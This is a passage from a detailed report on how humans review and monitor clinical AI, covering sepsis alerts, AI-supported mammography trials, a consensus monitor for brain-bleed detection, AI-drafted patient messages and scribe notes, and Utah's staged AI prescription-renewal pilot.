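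A prompt response seems to matter. TREWS, another sepsis system, ran at five US hospitals. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. But response time was not randomised, and clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest when the sepsis was obvious or the ward was well staffed.

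Alert fatigue reduces this response. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that staff evaluated almost 90% of TREWS alerts, while users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45%. If a model catches 62% of sepsis cases and staff respond to 90% of its alerts, they check an alert for about 56% of septic patients. At a 45% response rate, this falls to 28%. These estimates assume that staff are as likely to skip a true alert as a false one, which is plausible if they have stopped looking closely. If each check takes ten minutes, Tufts' hourly figures imply that staff would work more than four hours for each true alert.

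Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce this burden, but muting after a false alarm can suppress a later true one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. COMPOSER also mutes alerts for eight hours after a nurse reports no suspected infection, although it predicts sepsis only four hours ahead. If the nurse is wrong, or the patient gets worse soon afterwards, the next warning may come too late. Before choosing a muting period, a hospital can replay its silent-test data with different periods and count the true alerts each would suppress.

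## Breast screening: AI in place of one of two readers

Sepsis alerts add to hospital staff's work, but in breast screening researchers have tested whether AI can safely reduce it. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A large Swedish trial used an AI risk score to decide which mammograms only one radiologist would read.

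### What a second reader adds

Radiologists in screening programmes read hundreds of images a week, nearly all of them normal. A second reader catches some of the cancers that the first one misses. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis which found that double reading detects an extra 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. Double reading can also lead to more false alarms, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

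Even with two readers, Germany's screening programme detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

German radiologists read independently of each other, but in Skåne, the Swedish region where the trial took place, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment. This makes the second opinion less independent, as it does when a reviewer sees the AI's result first. Swedish double reading may therefore have been easier for AI to match than German double reading.

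### How the Swedish trial used the score

The trial, called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), recruited women at four screening sites from April 2021 to December 2022. After a radiographer had taken each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. The women and radiographers did not know which group a mammogram was in, but the radiologists did.

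In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each level. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Earlier tests on stored images supported this cutoff, since 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were in mammograms that scored 10.

The software also helped the radiologists to read. They saw every score, and for scores of 8 or more they could see marks on suspicious areas after first reading the images without them. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they had instructions to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. MASAI tested these measures together, so its results don't show that a programme could drop second readers if it lacked the marks or the experienced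 staff.

Lång and colleagues set a safety check in advance: once 80,000 women had enrolled, the trial would continue only if the AI group's detection rate was above 3 cancers per 1,000. The rate was 6.1. The check was lenient, because a rate 40% below the 5.1 per 1,000 found by standard reading would still have passed.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

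| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 0.56 |
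| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms.

### Why the trial waited for interval cancers

The number of cancers found at screening can't show how many the radiologists missed. When a radiologist clears a mammogram, nobody does further tests, so a missed cancer is usually found only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. If dropping second readers did serious harm, the interval cancer rate should rise.

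Researchers need years to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, because women in the Swedish programme usually wait 18 months to two years for their next screening. Fewer than 2 in 1,000 women develop an interval cancer, so the trial needed about 100,000 participants. The first joined in April 2021, and Gommers and colleagues published the count in January 2026.

By then a newer version of Transpara was available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the new version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but that both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. These results are reassuring about the update, but the test used old images and cannot show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

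MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which means it tested whether the new method was at worst slightly less safe than the old one. The researchers decided beforehand that, given the saving in work, they would accept up to 20% more interval cancers. AI-supported reading would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates lay below 1.20. The upper end was 1.18, so it passed narrowly. At the trial's rate of 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women with standard reading, the result is compatible with anything from about 62 fewer to 32 more with AI-supported reading.

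Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", a claim that is too strong. The difference of 11 cases is smaller than chance would typically produce (one standard deviation is about 13). The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). This is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report these comparisons only descriptively.

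Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%, so better reading could have prevented at most about a third of these cases.

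### What the extra cancers mean

Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group (338 of 420 known cancers) and 73.8% in the other group (262 of 355). Doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number. This difference needs explaining before the higher sensitivity can be considered a clear improvement.

Chance may account for some of these. The rest are either cancers that standard reading would have found later or cancers that would never have caused trouble, and both kinds raise sensitivity. Finding the first kind sooner is a benefit if earlier treatment helps. Finding the second kind is called overdiagnosis, and it exposes women to treatment they don't need.

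Screening found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group and 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, considers the results a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round would be a better test, because the AI group should have fewer cancers then if AI mostly found them early.

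### Germany's larger but non-randomised study

MASAI used one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists at a single reading centre, whereas Germany's PRAIM study covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites, with machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that PRAIM's cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, or 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same.

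Two radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, so the study did not test less human review. The software, made by a company called Vara, labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal". Its safety net also checked the radiologists' decisions, alerting any radiologist who had cleared an examination that the AI rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts, changed their minds after 1,077, and went on to find 204 cancers. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

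The main weakness is that radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. Some used it to get quickly through the examinations labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This left more cancers in the comparison group and forced the researchers to change their analysis plan. They gave more weight to examinations that could plausibly have ended up in either group, judging by who read them and whether the AI had labelled them normal.

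Before this adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was only about 8% higher, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the statistical correction. The correction is reasonable, but it can't remove every difference between the groups. For example, some bias would remain if radiologists also moved the most suspicious-looking of the remaining examinations to their usual viewer. Eisemann and colleagues tested for this kind of bias with a placebo comparison and found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias is still possible. The researchers included Vara employees, and the study had not yet counted interval cancers.

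### Letting AI clear mammograms alone

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports fewer second readings but not screening without a radiologist. In a *Lancet* news release quoted by AJMC (2026), Gommers similarly said that the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads.

Eisemann and colleagues used PRAIM's data to calculate what would have happened if AI had cleared the 56.7% of examinations it labelled normal, with no radiologist looking at them. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than with standard reading, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Radiologists in the AI group had recalled 1,905 women whose examinations AI had labelled normal, and found cancer in only 20 of them. At the measured average of 39 seconds per examination, each reader would have spent about 84 hours on normal-labelled examinations for each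 of those 20 cancers.

However, this calculation counts only the cancers that radiologists found. As in a silent test, nobody acted on the AI's clearance alone, and a cancer that both the AI and radiologists missed would appear only in the later count of interval cancers. The label may also have made radiologists less careful. Among examinations the AI labelled normal, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 in the AI group and 25 in 107,164 in the comparison group, where the rate was nearly twice as high. The numbers are small and the groups were not randomised, but automation bias would produce this pattern. If it did, a careful reader could have found more than 20 cancers in the AI group.

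ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower, also compared AI alone with double reading. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reported that the two performed about equally well. Two radiologists again read the mammograms without seeing the AI's results, so the study did not test a service in which no radiologist reads them.

Approval of these products is a weak basis for removing the last reader. Vara's software has a CE mark, the European certification for medical devices, but Eisemann and colleagues describe it as a device to assist radiologists. Certification for that purpose doesn't cover replacing them. Eisemann and colleagues want the risks and legal implications assessed first, and then guidelines that define when AI-supported reading can replace double reading.

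Screening programmes are already adopting AI support. Lund University says that many Swedish regions have started using it, and ScienceBlog reports adoption in Denmark and further randomised trials in Norway, Australia and the UK. A programme that wanted to go further could start with the mammograms that have the lowest AI scores, as Utah has tried removing physician review of AI prescription renewals in stages. It would still have to wait at each stage to see how many interval cancers appeared. Second readings of a random sample would give some earlier warning, but not much. If a second reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women, checking 10,000 single-read mammograms would find only about four missed cancers, and probably fewer among those with low scores.

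### Monitoring before the truth is known

Hospitals also need to know which of today's AI results to doubt. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford monitor meant to flag doubtful results from software that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. It uses five other models trained to do the same job. Each reads the scan separately, and the monitor counts how many agree with the main AI. The monitor doesn't need access to the main AI's inner workings, which vendors usually keep secret. The physician sees the result as a red, yellow or green signal, according to Carey in *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*.

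If the main AI reports a bleed, the monitor signals low confidence when two or fewer of the five submodels agree. If the main AI reports no bleed, the monitor signals low confidence only when all five disagree. Whenever the monitor signals low confidence, a radiologist should disregard the AI's answer and read the scan as usual.

Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 stored scans, using a commercial AI cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The AI was wrong on 138 of 1,617 scans (8.5%) when all five submodels agreed with it, and on 454 of 1,302 (35%) when at least one disagreed. Agreement therefore helps show which results to trust.

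How much the warnings help depends on how common bleeds are. The table compares the relative gain in accuracy with the share of scans that a radiologist would re-examine even though the AI had been right.

| Scans with a bleed | AI reports a bleed: gain | Needless reviews | AI reports no bleed: gain | Needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
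| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% is less impressive than it sounds. When only 5% of patients have a bleed, the monitor would raise the share of the AI's positive results that are correct from about 46% to about 63%. For negative results at the same prevalence, the needless reviews outweigh the gain. All these figures assume that the radiologist reads every flagged scan correctly, which no real reviewer does.

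### Why agreement is not proof

The main AI missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in the test. All five submodels also missed 117 of those 532 (22%). If each submodel had independently missed 20% of bleeds, all five would have missed the same one only about 3 times in 10,000. They failed together much more often than that. This is the covariance problem from the arithmetic of review, and it arose because the same scans were hard for all five, mainly those with very small bleeds or with something else that looked like a bleed.

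Shared training data could make this worse. Fang and colleagues trained the submodels on a public collection of scans and could not find out whether the commercial AI was also trained on it.

A unanimous all-clear could also do harm, because a radiologist may look less closely at a scan that every model has wrongly cleared. Among the test scans that all six models cleared, 12% had a bleed. The test set contained an unusually high share of bleeds, but if only 5% of patients had one, the figure would still be about 0.9%.

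Hospitals could also track agreement over time. A sudden drop might mean that a new scanner or a different mix of patients has affected the AI. Steady agreement would be less informative, because the same change could affect all six models in the same way. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that the monitor also performed unevenly across sex, age and racial groups. They want policymakers to consider allowing deployment only if vendors enable performance monitoring. As with any selective review, radiologists should still check a random sample of the unanimous cases, preferably without seeing the AI's answer.

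## Drafted patient messages and clinical notes: what reviewers miss

An error in a doctor's message or notes may never be discovered, whereas a missed breast cancer usually is within a few years. Clinics that use generative AI to draft these texts therefore depend on a clinician to read and approve each one.

### From draft to signature

Many clinics let patients message their doctor through a portal (a website or app linked to their medical record). A language model reads the message, often with some of the record, and drafts a reply. The clinician then sends the draft, edits it, or writes their own. More than 100 health systems use such tools, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

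*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Most live pilots ran inside Epic's record system, often with GPT-4. Clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all needed editing. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies and did not reliably save time. Drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply in a New York University study described in TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

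An AI scribe records and transcribes a consultation, then uses a language model to turn the transcript into a structured note, which the clinician corrects and signs. *For the record*, a review of this technology, points out that transcribing and writing the note need different skills. Transcription has to reproduce what people said, while writing the note means judging what matters clinically and what can safely be left out.

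Clinicians can check a drafted note against what they remember of the visit, but when they check a drafted reply they have only the patient's message and the record, and they may never have met the patient.

### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians check drafted replies. They recruited 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and "send" in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

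- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Medical Economics reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

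Before review, 22% of the drafts were faulty. About 15% were still faulty afterwards, assuming the physicians did not spoil any of the sound ones. The published summaries don't give a false override rate, so the net benefit is unknown. By the break-even formula, a reviewer who catches 33% of errors and spoils 2% of sound drafts adds more errors than they remove when fewer than about 6% of drafts are faulty, though a missed case of ketoacidosis does far more harm than a clumsy edit.

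The 33% is a rough estimate because it comes from only four errors, and others might be much easier or harder to spot. The detection rate could be higher in a real clinic, because physicians answering fictitious patients have less at stake. But it could also be lower in a clinic with a better system. More than one in five drafts in the experiment was faulty, yet Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine, and a better system would produce much longer runs of good drafts. The physicians didn't seem to notice a problem, since 90% said in a survey afterwards that they trusted the drafts and 75% thought them safe to use.

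More experienced reviewers might do better, but probably not well enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

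### How a draft changes the reply

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment, run in 2023, that shows what can happen if nobody corrects a draft. GPT-4 generated 100 questions from imaginary cancer patients, an oncologist edited them to make them realistic, and GPT-4 then drafted an answer to each. Six radiation oncologists first answered a set of questions themselves and then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

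In 11 of their 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologists judged that sending the draft unedited risked severe harm, and in one (0.6%) that it risked death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey the urgency of the problem, as in Biro and colleagues' clot and ketoacidosis examples. If 77 of every 1,000 drafts were dangerous and reviewers caught a third of those, about 51 would still reach patients. This calculation combines two small simulations from different specialties, so it shows only that the remaining risk could be considerable.

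Oncologists also told patients different things when they edited a GPT-4 draft than when they wrote the reply themselves. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The drafts were less likely than the oncologists' own replies to include an instruction to come in or the doctor's next steps, and more likely to include general education and self-care advice. The content of the edited drafts was clearly different from that of the oncologists' own replies, but not detectably different from that of the unedited drafts.

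The oncologists also agreed with one another more when they started from a draft. Chen and colleagues found that Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely, rose from 0.10 to 0.52. This consistency benefits patients if the draft is right, but if it is wrong, several doctors may make the same mistake. A clinic could reduce this risk by asking clinicians to record how urgent a message is before they see the draft.

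Newer models write better drafts. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from a hospital's own systems, built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the higher-rated drafts to need less editing. The study did not establish whether the drafts were safe, and it is not known whether clinicians would catch a smaller share of the errors that remain in better drafts.

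### Errors in AI-written notes

The University of California, Davis, tested an AI scribe in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*). They scored each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. The table counts scores of 4 and 5 as serious.

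| Error | Notes affected | Notes with a serious case | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) | The note left out the patient's weight loss and fatigue |
| Invention | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) | The note added an instruction to start aspirin |
| Real information wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) | The note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's |

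About a third of the notes had at least one error, and 19 (5.3%) had a serious one. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error that could have done serious harm. Omissions were the most common error, but 22% of the errors involving invented content were serious, compared with 11% of omissions. There is no separate rate for wrong attributions because the survey's categories combine them with irrelevant details.

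Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, compared seven commercial scribes more strictly. Actors performed eight consultations, and the researchers checked every AI summary against a transcript that a person had verified. Four doctors then rated the severity of each error. For every 1,000 errors, the results work out as follows:

| Error | Number | Rated very relevant or fatal |
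|---|---|---|
| Omission | 838 | 44 |
| Statement that contradicted the recording | 83 | 15 |
| Invention | 78 | 15 |

An invented statement was more than three times as likely to be severe as an omission. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 60% of the severe errors, so a reviewer who looks only for false statements would miss most of them.

The scribes made a median of between one and six omissions per consultation, depending on the product. They did well on a consultation about a headache, in which the doctor gave a clear diagnosis and plan, and badly on one about a rash whose cause was uncertain. Summary length depended more on the product than on the consultation, so an 11-minute visit got about as many words as a 5-minute one. Clinicians may therefore need to check the notes more carefully after a visit that was long or ended without a firm diagnosis.

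Draper and colleagues found far more omissions than the Davis physicians did. Some of the gap comes from different definitions, because Draper's team counted any clinical detail missing from the summary, while the physicians counted only what they would have written down themselves. But the physicians were also rating their own notes, typically about four hours after the visit, and could report only the omissions they noticed. The Davis figure of 18% is therefore probably too low.

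Published error rates can also look reassuring because of the unit or definition they use. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* cites research that found inventions in about 1.5% of sentences and omissions in about 3.5%. If each sentence in a 30-sentence note independently had a 1.5% chance of containing an invention, 36% of notes would contain at least one (1 − 0.985³⁰). Errors probably cluster in difficult notes, which would lower that figure. *Beyond human ears* adds that some studies count only false statements as errors while others include omissions, so a hospital should check both the unit and the definition before comparing vendors' rates.

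### Why an omission is harder to catch

Omissions are harder for reviewers to catch than false statements. A doctor who reads that a patient has diabetes can remember that the patient doesn't, but nothing in the note prompts the doctor to recall a missing fact. Because a good note also leaves out most of what people said, the doctor can't tell from its brevity whether it omits small talk or a symptom of cancer.

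The draft about the sick child left out the warning signs of ketoacidosis and gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which might have been reasonable for another child. Only 5 of the 20 physicians caught the omission. But at most 7 caught each of the other errors, so the experiment is weak evidence that omissions are harder to spot. The stronger reason to expect this is that reviewers have to search the source as well as the draft to find an omission, as they do with police case summaries.

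A doctor checks a visit note against a recording or their own memory. The consultations in Draper and colleagues' study averaged about seven minutes, and a doctor who replayed each one to look for omissions would probably lose much of the time the scribe saved. If the doctor doesn't notice that the note omits a symptom, a colleague who reads the record a year later can't tell that the patient mentioned it.

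Fixed fields make omissions easier to see, because a missing answer leaves a blank. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record medication histories, including each drug's name, strength and directions. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, and only 10 of those errors were omissions. The video probably helped too. A clinic could likewise require entries for medication changes, urgent symptoms and follow-up in ordinary notes. Before reading the draft, the doctor could also list the two or three points it must include.

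*Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the documents agree most clearly that clinicians need to verify AI-written notes, but not on what verification involves. AIDH, an Australasian digital-health body, wants the clinician to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete", while Manitoba's medical regulator requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content. Completeness is the hardest of these to confirm, and telling clinicians to check for it doesn't give them more time to do so.

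### Monitoring text that has no single right answer

A clinical note has no later outcome to test it against, so a hospital can score the drafts, audit a sample, track clinicians' edits or have a second model read every draft.

A scoring rubric breaks quality into parts that reviewers can rate separately. The Davis rubric took a median of 38 seconds to complete. It gave each note up to one point for each of four kinds of error (omissions, inventions, wrong inclusions and bias) and deducted 0.2 points for each level of severity:

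total score = Σ (1 − 0.2 × severity)

A note's total score can hide its worst errors. A note with one error of severity 5, which poses an imminent risk of harm, scores 3.0 out of 4. A note with three errors of severity 2, such as an incorrect date for a COVID-19 exposure, scores 2.8 and looks worse. Draper and colleagues avoided this by also using an exponential scale, on which one fatal error counts about as much as 31 negligible ones. The choice of scale and the severity ratings are still judgements, so a hospital should count serious errors separately instead of relying on a total.

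Rubrics for patient messages can also reward the wrong qualities. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Kaur and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's replies scored higher than doctors' for empathy and readability, but their accuracy scores did not differ significantly. If a clinic averaged those scores, a reply containing bad advice could still score well because it was kind and readable.

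Audits of randomly chosen notes can reveal errors that the original reviewer missed, if someone else does them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited their own notes, so they could easily overlook the same errors again. An independent auditor with the recording would find more errors, particularly omissions, but would need much more time and the patient's permission to listen.

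Small audits also miss changes in the error rate. Suppose that 5% of a scribe's drafts contain a serious error, and a hospital audits 100 drafts a month and investigates if 10 or more contain one. It would raise a false alarm in about 3% of months. But if an update doubled the error rate to 10%, the hospital would find fewer than 10 such drafts in 45% of months, even if its auditors caught every error.

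Edit logs cost almost nothing and can cover every draft. The Davis vendor counted the words that the physician added, deleted or replaced, then divided that count by the number of words in the final note. Among the 960 notes with usable data, the median was 9%, and physicians left 14.9% of notes unchanged.

The untouched 14.9% might all have been accurate, since 68% of the rated drafts had no errors, or some physicians might have signed them unread. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, which probably reflects writing style as much as the scribe's mistakes. This measure also doesn't show how serious an error was. Correcting one word in a 400-word note counts as a 0.25% edit, while rewording a 40-word paragraph can count as 10%. One draft included a mistaken instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, and the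 physician gave that error the highest severity rating.

As Chen and colleagues found, few edits also do not mean that the clinician would have given the same answer unaided. Logs are more useful for spotting changes, such as when a physician who used to edit most notes starts signing them unedited. To find out whether that physician has stopped reading the notes, the hospital could check review times or put known errors into a few test drafts, as Biro and colleagues did.

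A second language model can score every note. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* found that models trained on clinicians' ratings could closely reproduce them. The models were weaker on medication changes, where mistakes can be especially dangerous, perhaps because the clinicians' own ratings of that section were less consistent. A model trained to match reviewers' ratings can also learn to miss the same problems they do. Without the transcript, it can recognise a well-organised note but can't tell whether the note left out something the patient said.

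A hospital could therefore use the judge and the edit log to select suspicious notes, then have people check those notes and a random sample of the rest against the recordings.

### Adjudicating disagreements

Each of these methods eventually compares an AI's answer with a person's, and the person may be wrong. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) studied a task where an expert could decide which was right. US hospitals must report whether they gave sepsis patients a required set of treatments on time. Staff called abstractors follow 63 steps to review each patient's chart and decide whether the case passes, fails or falls outside the measure.

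A language-model system classified 100 charts that abstractors at UC San Diego had already classified, and it agreed with them on 90. A physician who chaired the hospital's sepsis committee examined the other 10 and sided with the system on 4 and the abstractor on 6. In two of those four, the abstractor had overlooked a clearly documented suspicion of infection. The system's mistakes included confusing palliative radiotherapy with a decision to give comfort care only.

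If the hospital had treated the abstractors' answers as the truth, it would have put the system's error rate at 10% and the abstractors' at zero. After adjudication, the rates were 6% and 4%, assuming that both were right whenever they agreed. The abstractors were wrong in 4 of the 10 disagreements, but ten are too few to say how often the human is wrong when the two disagree, since that result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

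Agreed cases need checking too. The physician reviewed nine of the 90, chosen at random, and found no mistakes, but a sample that small can't rule out shared errors in as many as a quarter of the 90.

Adjudication also showed the developers what to fix. In three of the six cases the system got wrong, it lacked data such as blood pressure readings from an arterial line, which the team then added. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a later version, covering 301 patients, in which three experts reviewed each case. The system agreed with them 92% of the time, and the team used the adjudicated cases to keep improving it during the trial.

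Human records contain errors in other fields as well. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared a model's output with data that staff had entered in the routine way. Manual review found that about 7.5% of the staff's entries were wrong, so a system that made no errors would score only about 92.5% when measured against them.

Clinicians' edits to drafted messages and notes call for the same caution. If a doctor deletes a draft's advice to go to the emergency department, the edit is logged as a correction, but the draft may have been right. A clinic could measure how often reviewers make a good draft worse by having a second clinician examine a sample of edits without knowing which version came from the AI. Biro and colleagues' published results do not show how often this happens.

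## Utah's prescription renewals: removing physician review in stages

Utah is testing whether physicians can stop approving an AI system's decisions about repeat prescriptions, whereas clinics that draft messages and notes with AI expect clinicians to keep approving them. *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) describes a pilot in which Doctronic's software handles renewals for about 190 drugs. Physicians check every renewal at first, and check fewer later if the state is satisfied with the results.

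Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive state rules temporarily so that companies can test AI products. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't otherwise allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough.

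### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite its title, this is the final version, which the state and the company signed in October 2025.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that records what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

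The original list had 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It left out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The last exclusion does not cover every drug for which test results matter. Metformin, a diabetes drug, is on the list, although the memorandum gives it as an example of a drug for which a recent kidney test matters.

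The software must escalate a case if the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. A patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician, so one human check remains even after physicians stop reviewing each case.

### The three stages

| Stage | Cases covered in the signed agreement | Physician review |
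|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Each group of medications now moves to stage 2 separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The signed agreement set the threshold at 250 patients, but the state has since changed the rule. Published accounts differ on the threshold. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, refers to the first 250 patients, while *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, refers to 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.

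The change makes the test stricter. Under a single total, a few hundred renewals of cholesterol and blood-pressure drugs could have ended advance review for blood thinners that the pilot had hardly tested. The agreement sorts its drugs into nine classes. If each class counts as a group, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every class reaches stage 2. But the cardiovascular class contains more than 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average only about six per drug.

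The signed agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often the AI approves a request and how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing threshold for these measures. The office's general policy requires a tool to reach a specific rate of agreement with physicians before they review less of its work. No such figure has been published for Doctronic, so outsiders can't tell which results would stop the pilot from advancing.

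### The first five months

The state released results from the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report the percentages but not the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows:

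| The AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Escalate (28%) | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Thought the AI overly cautious | 87 |

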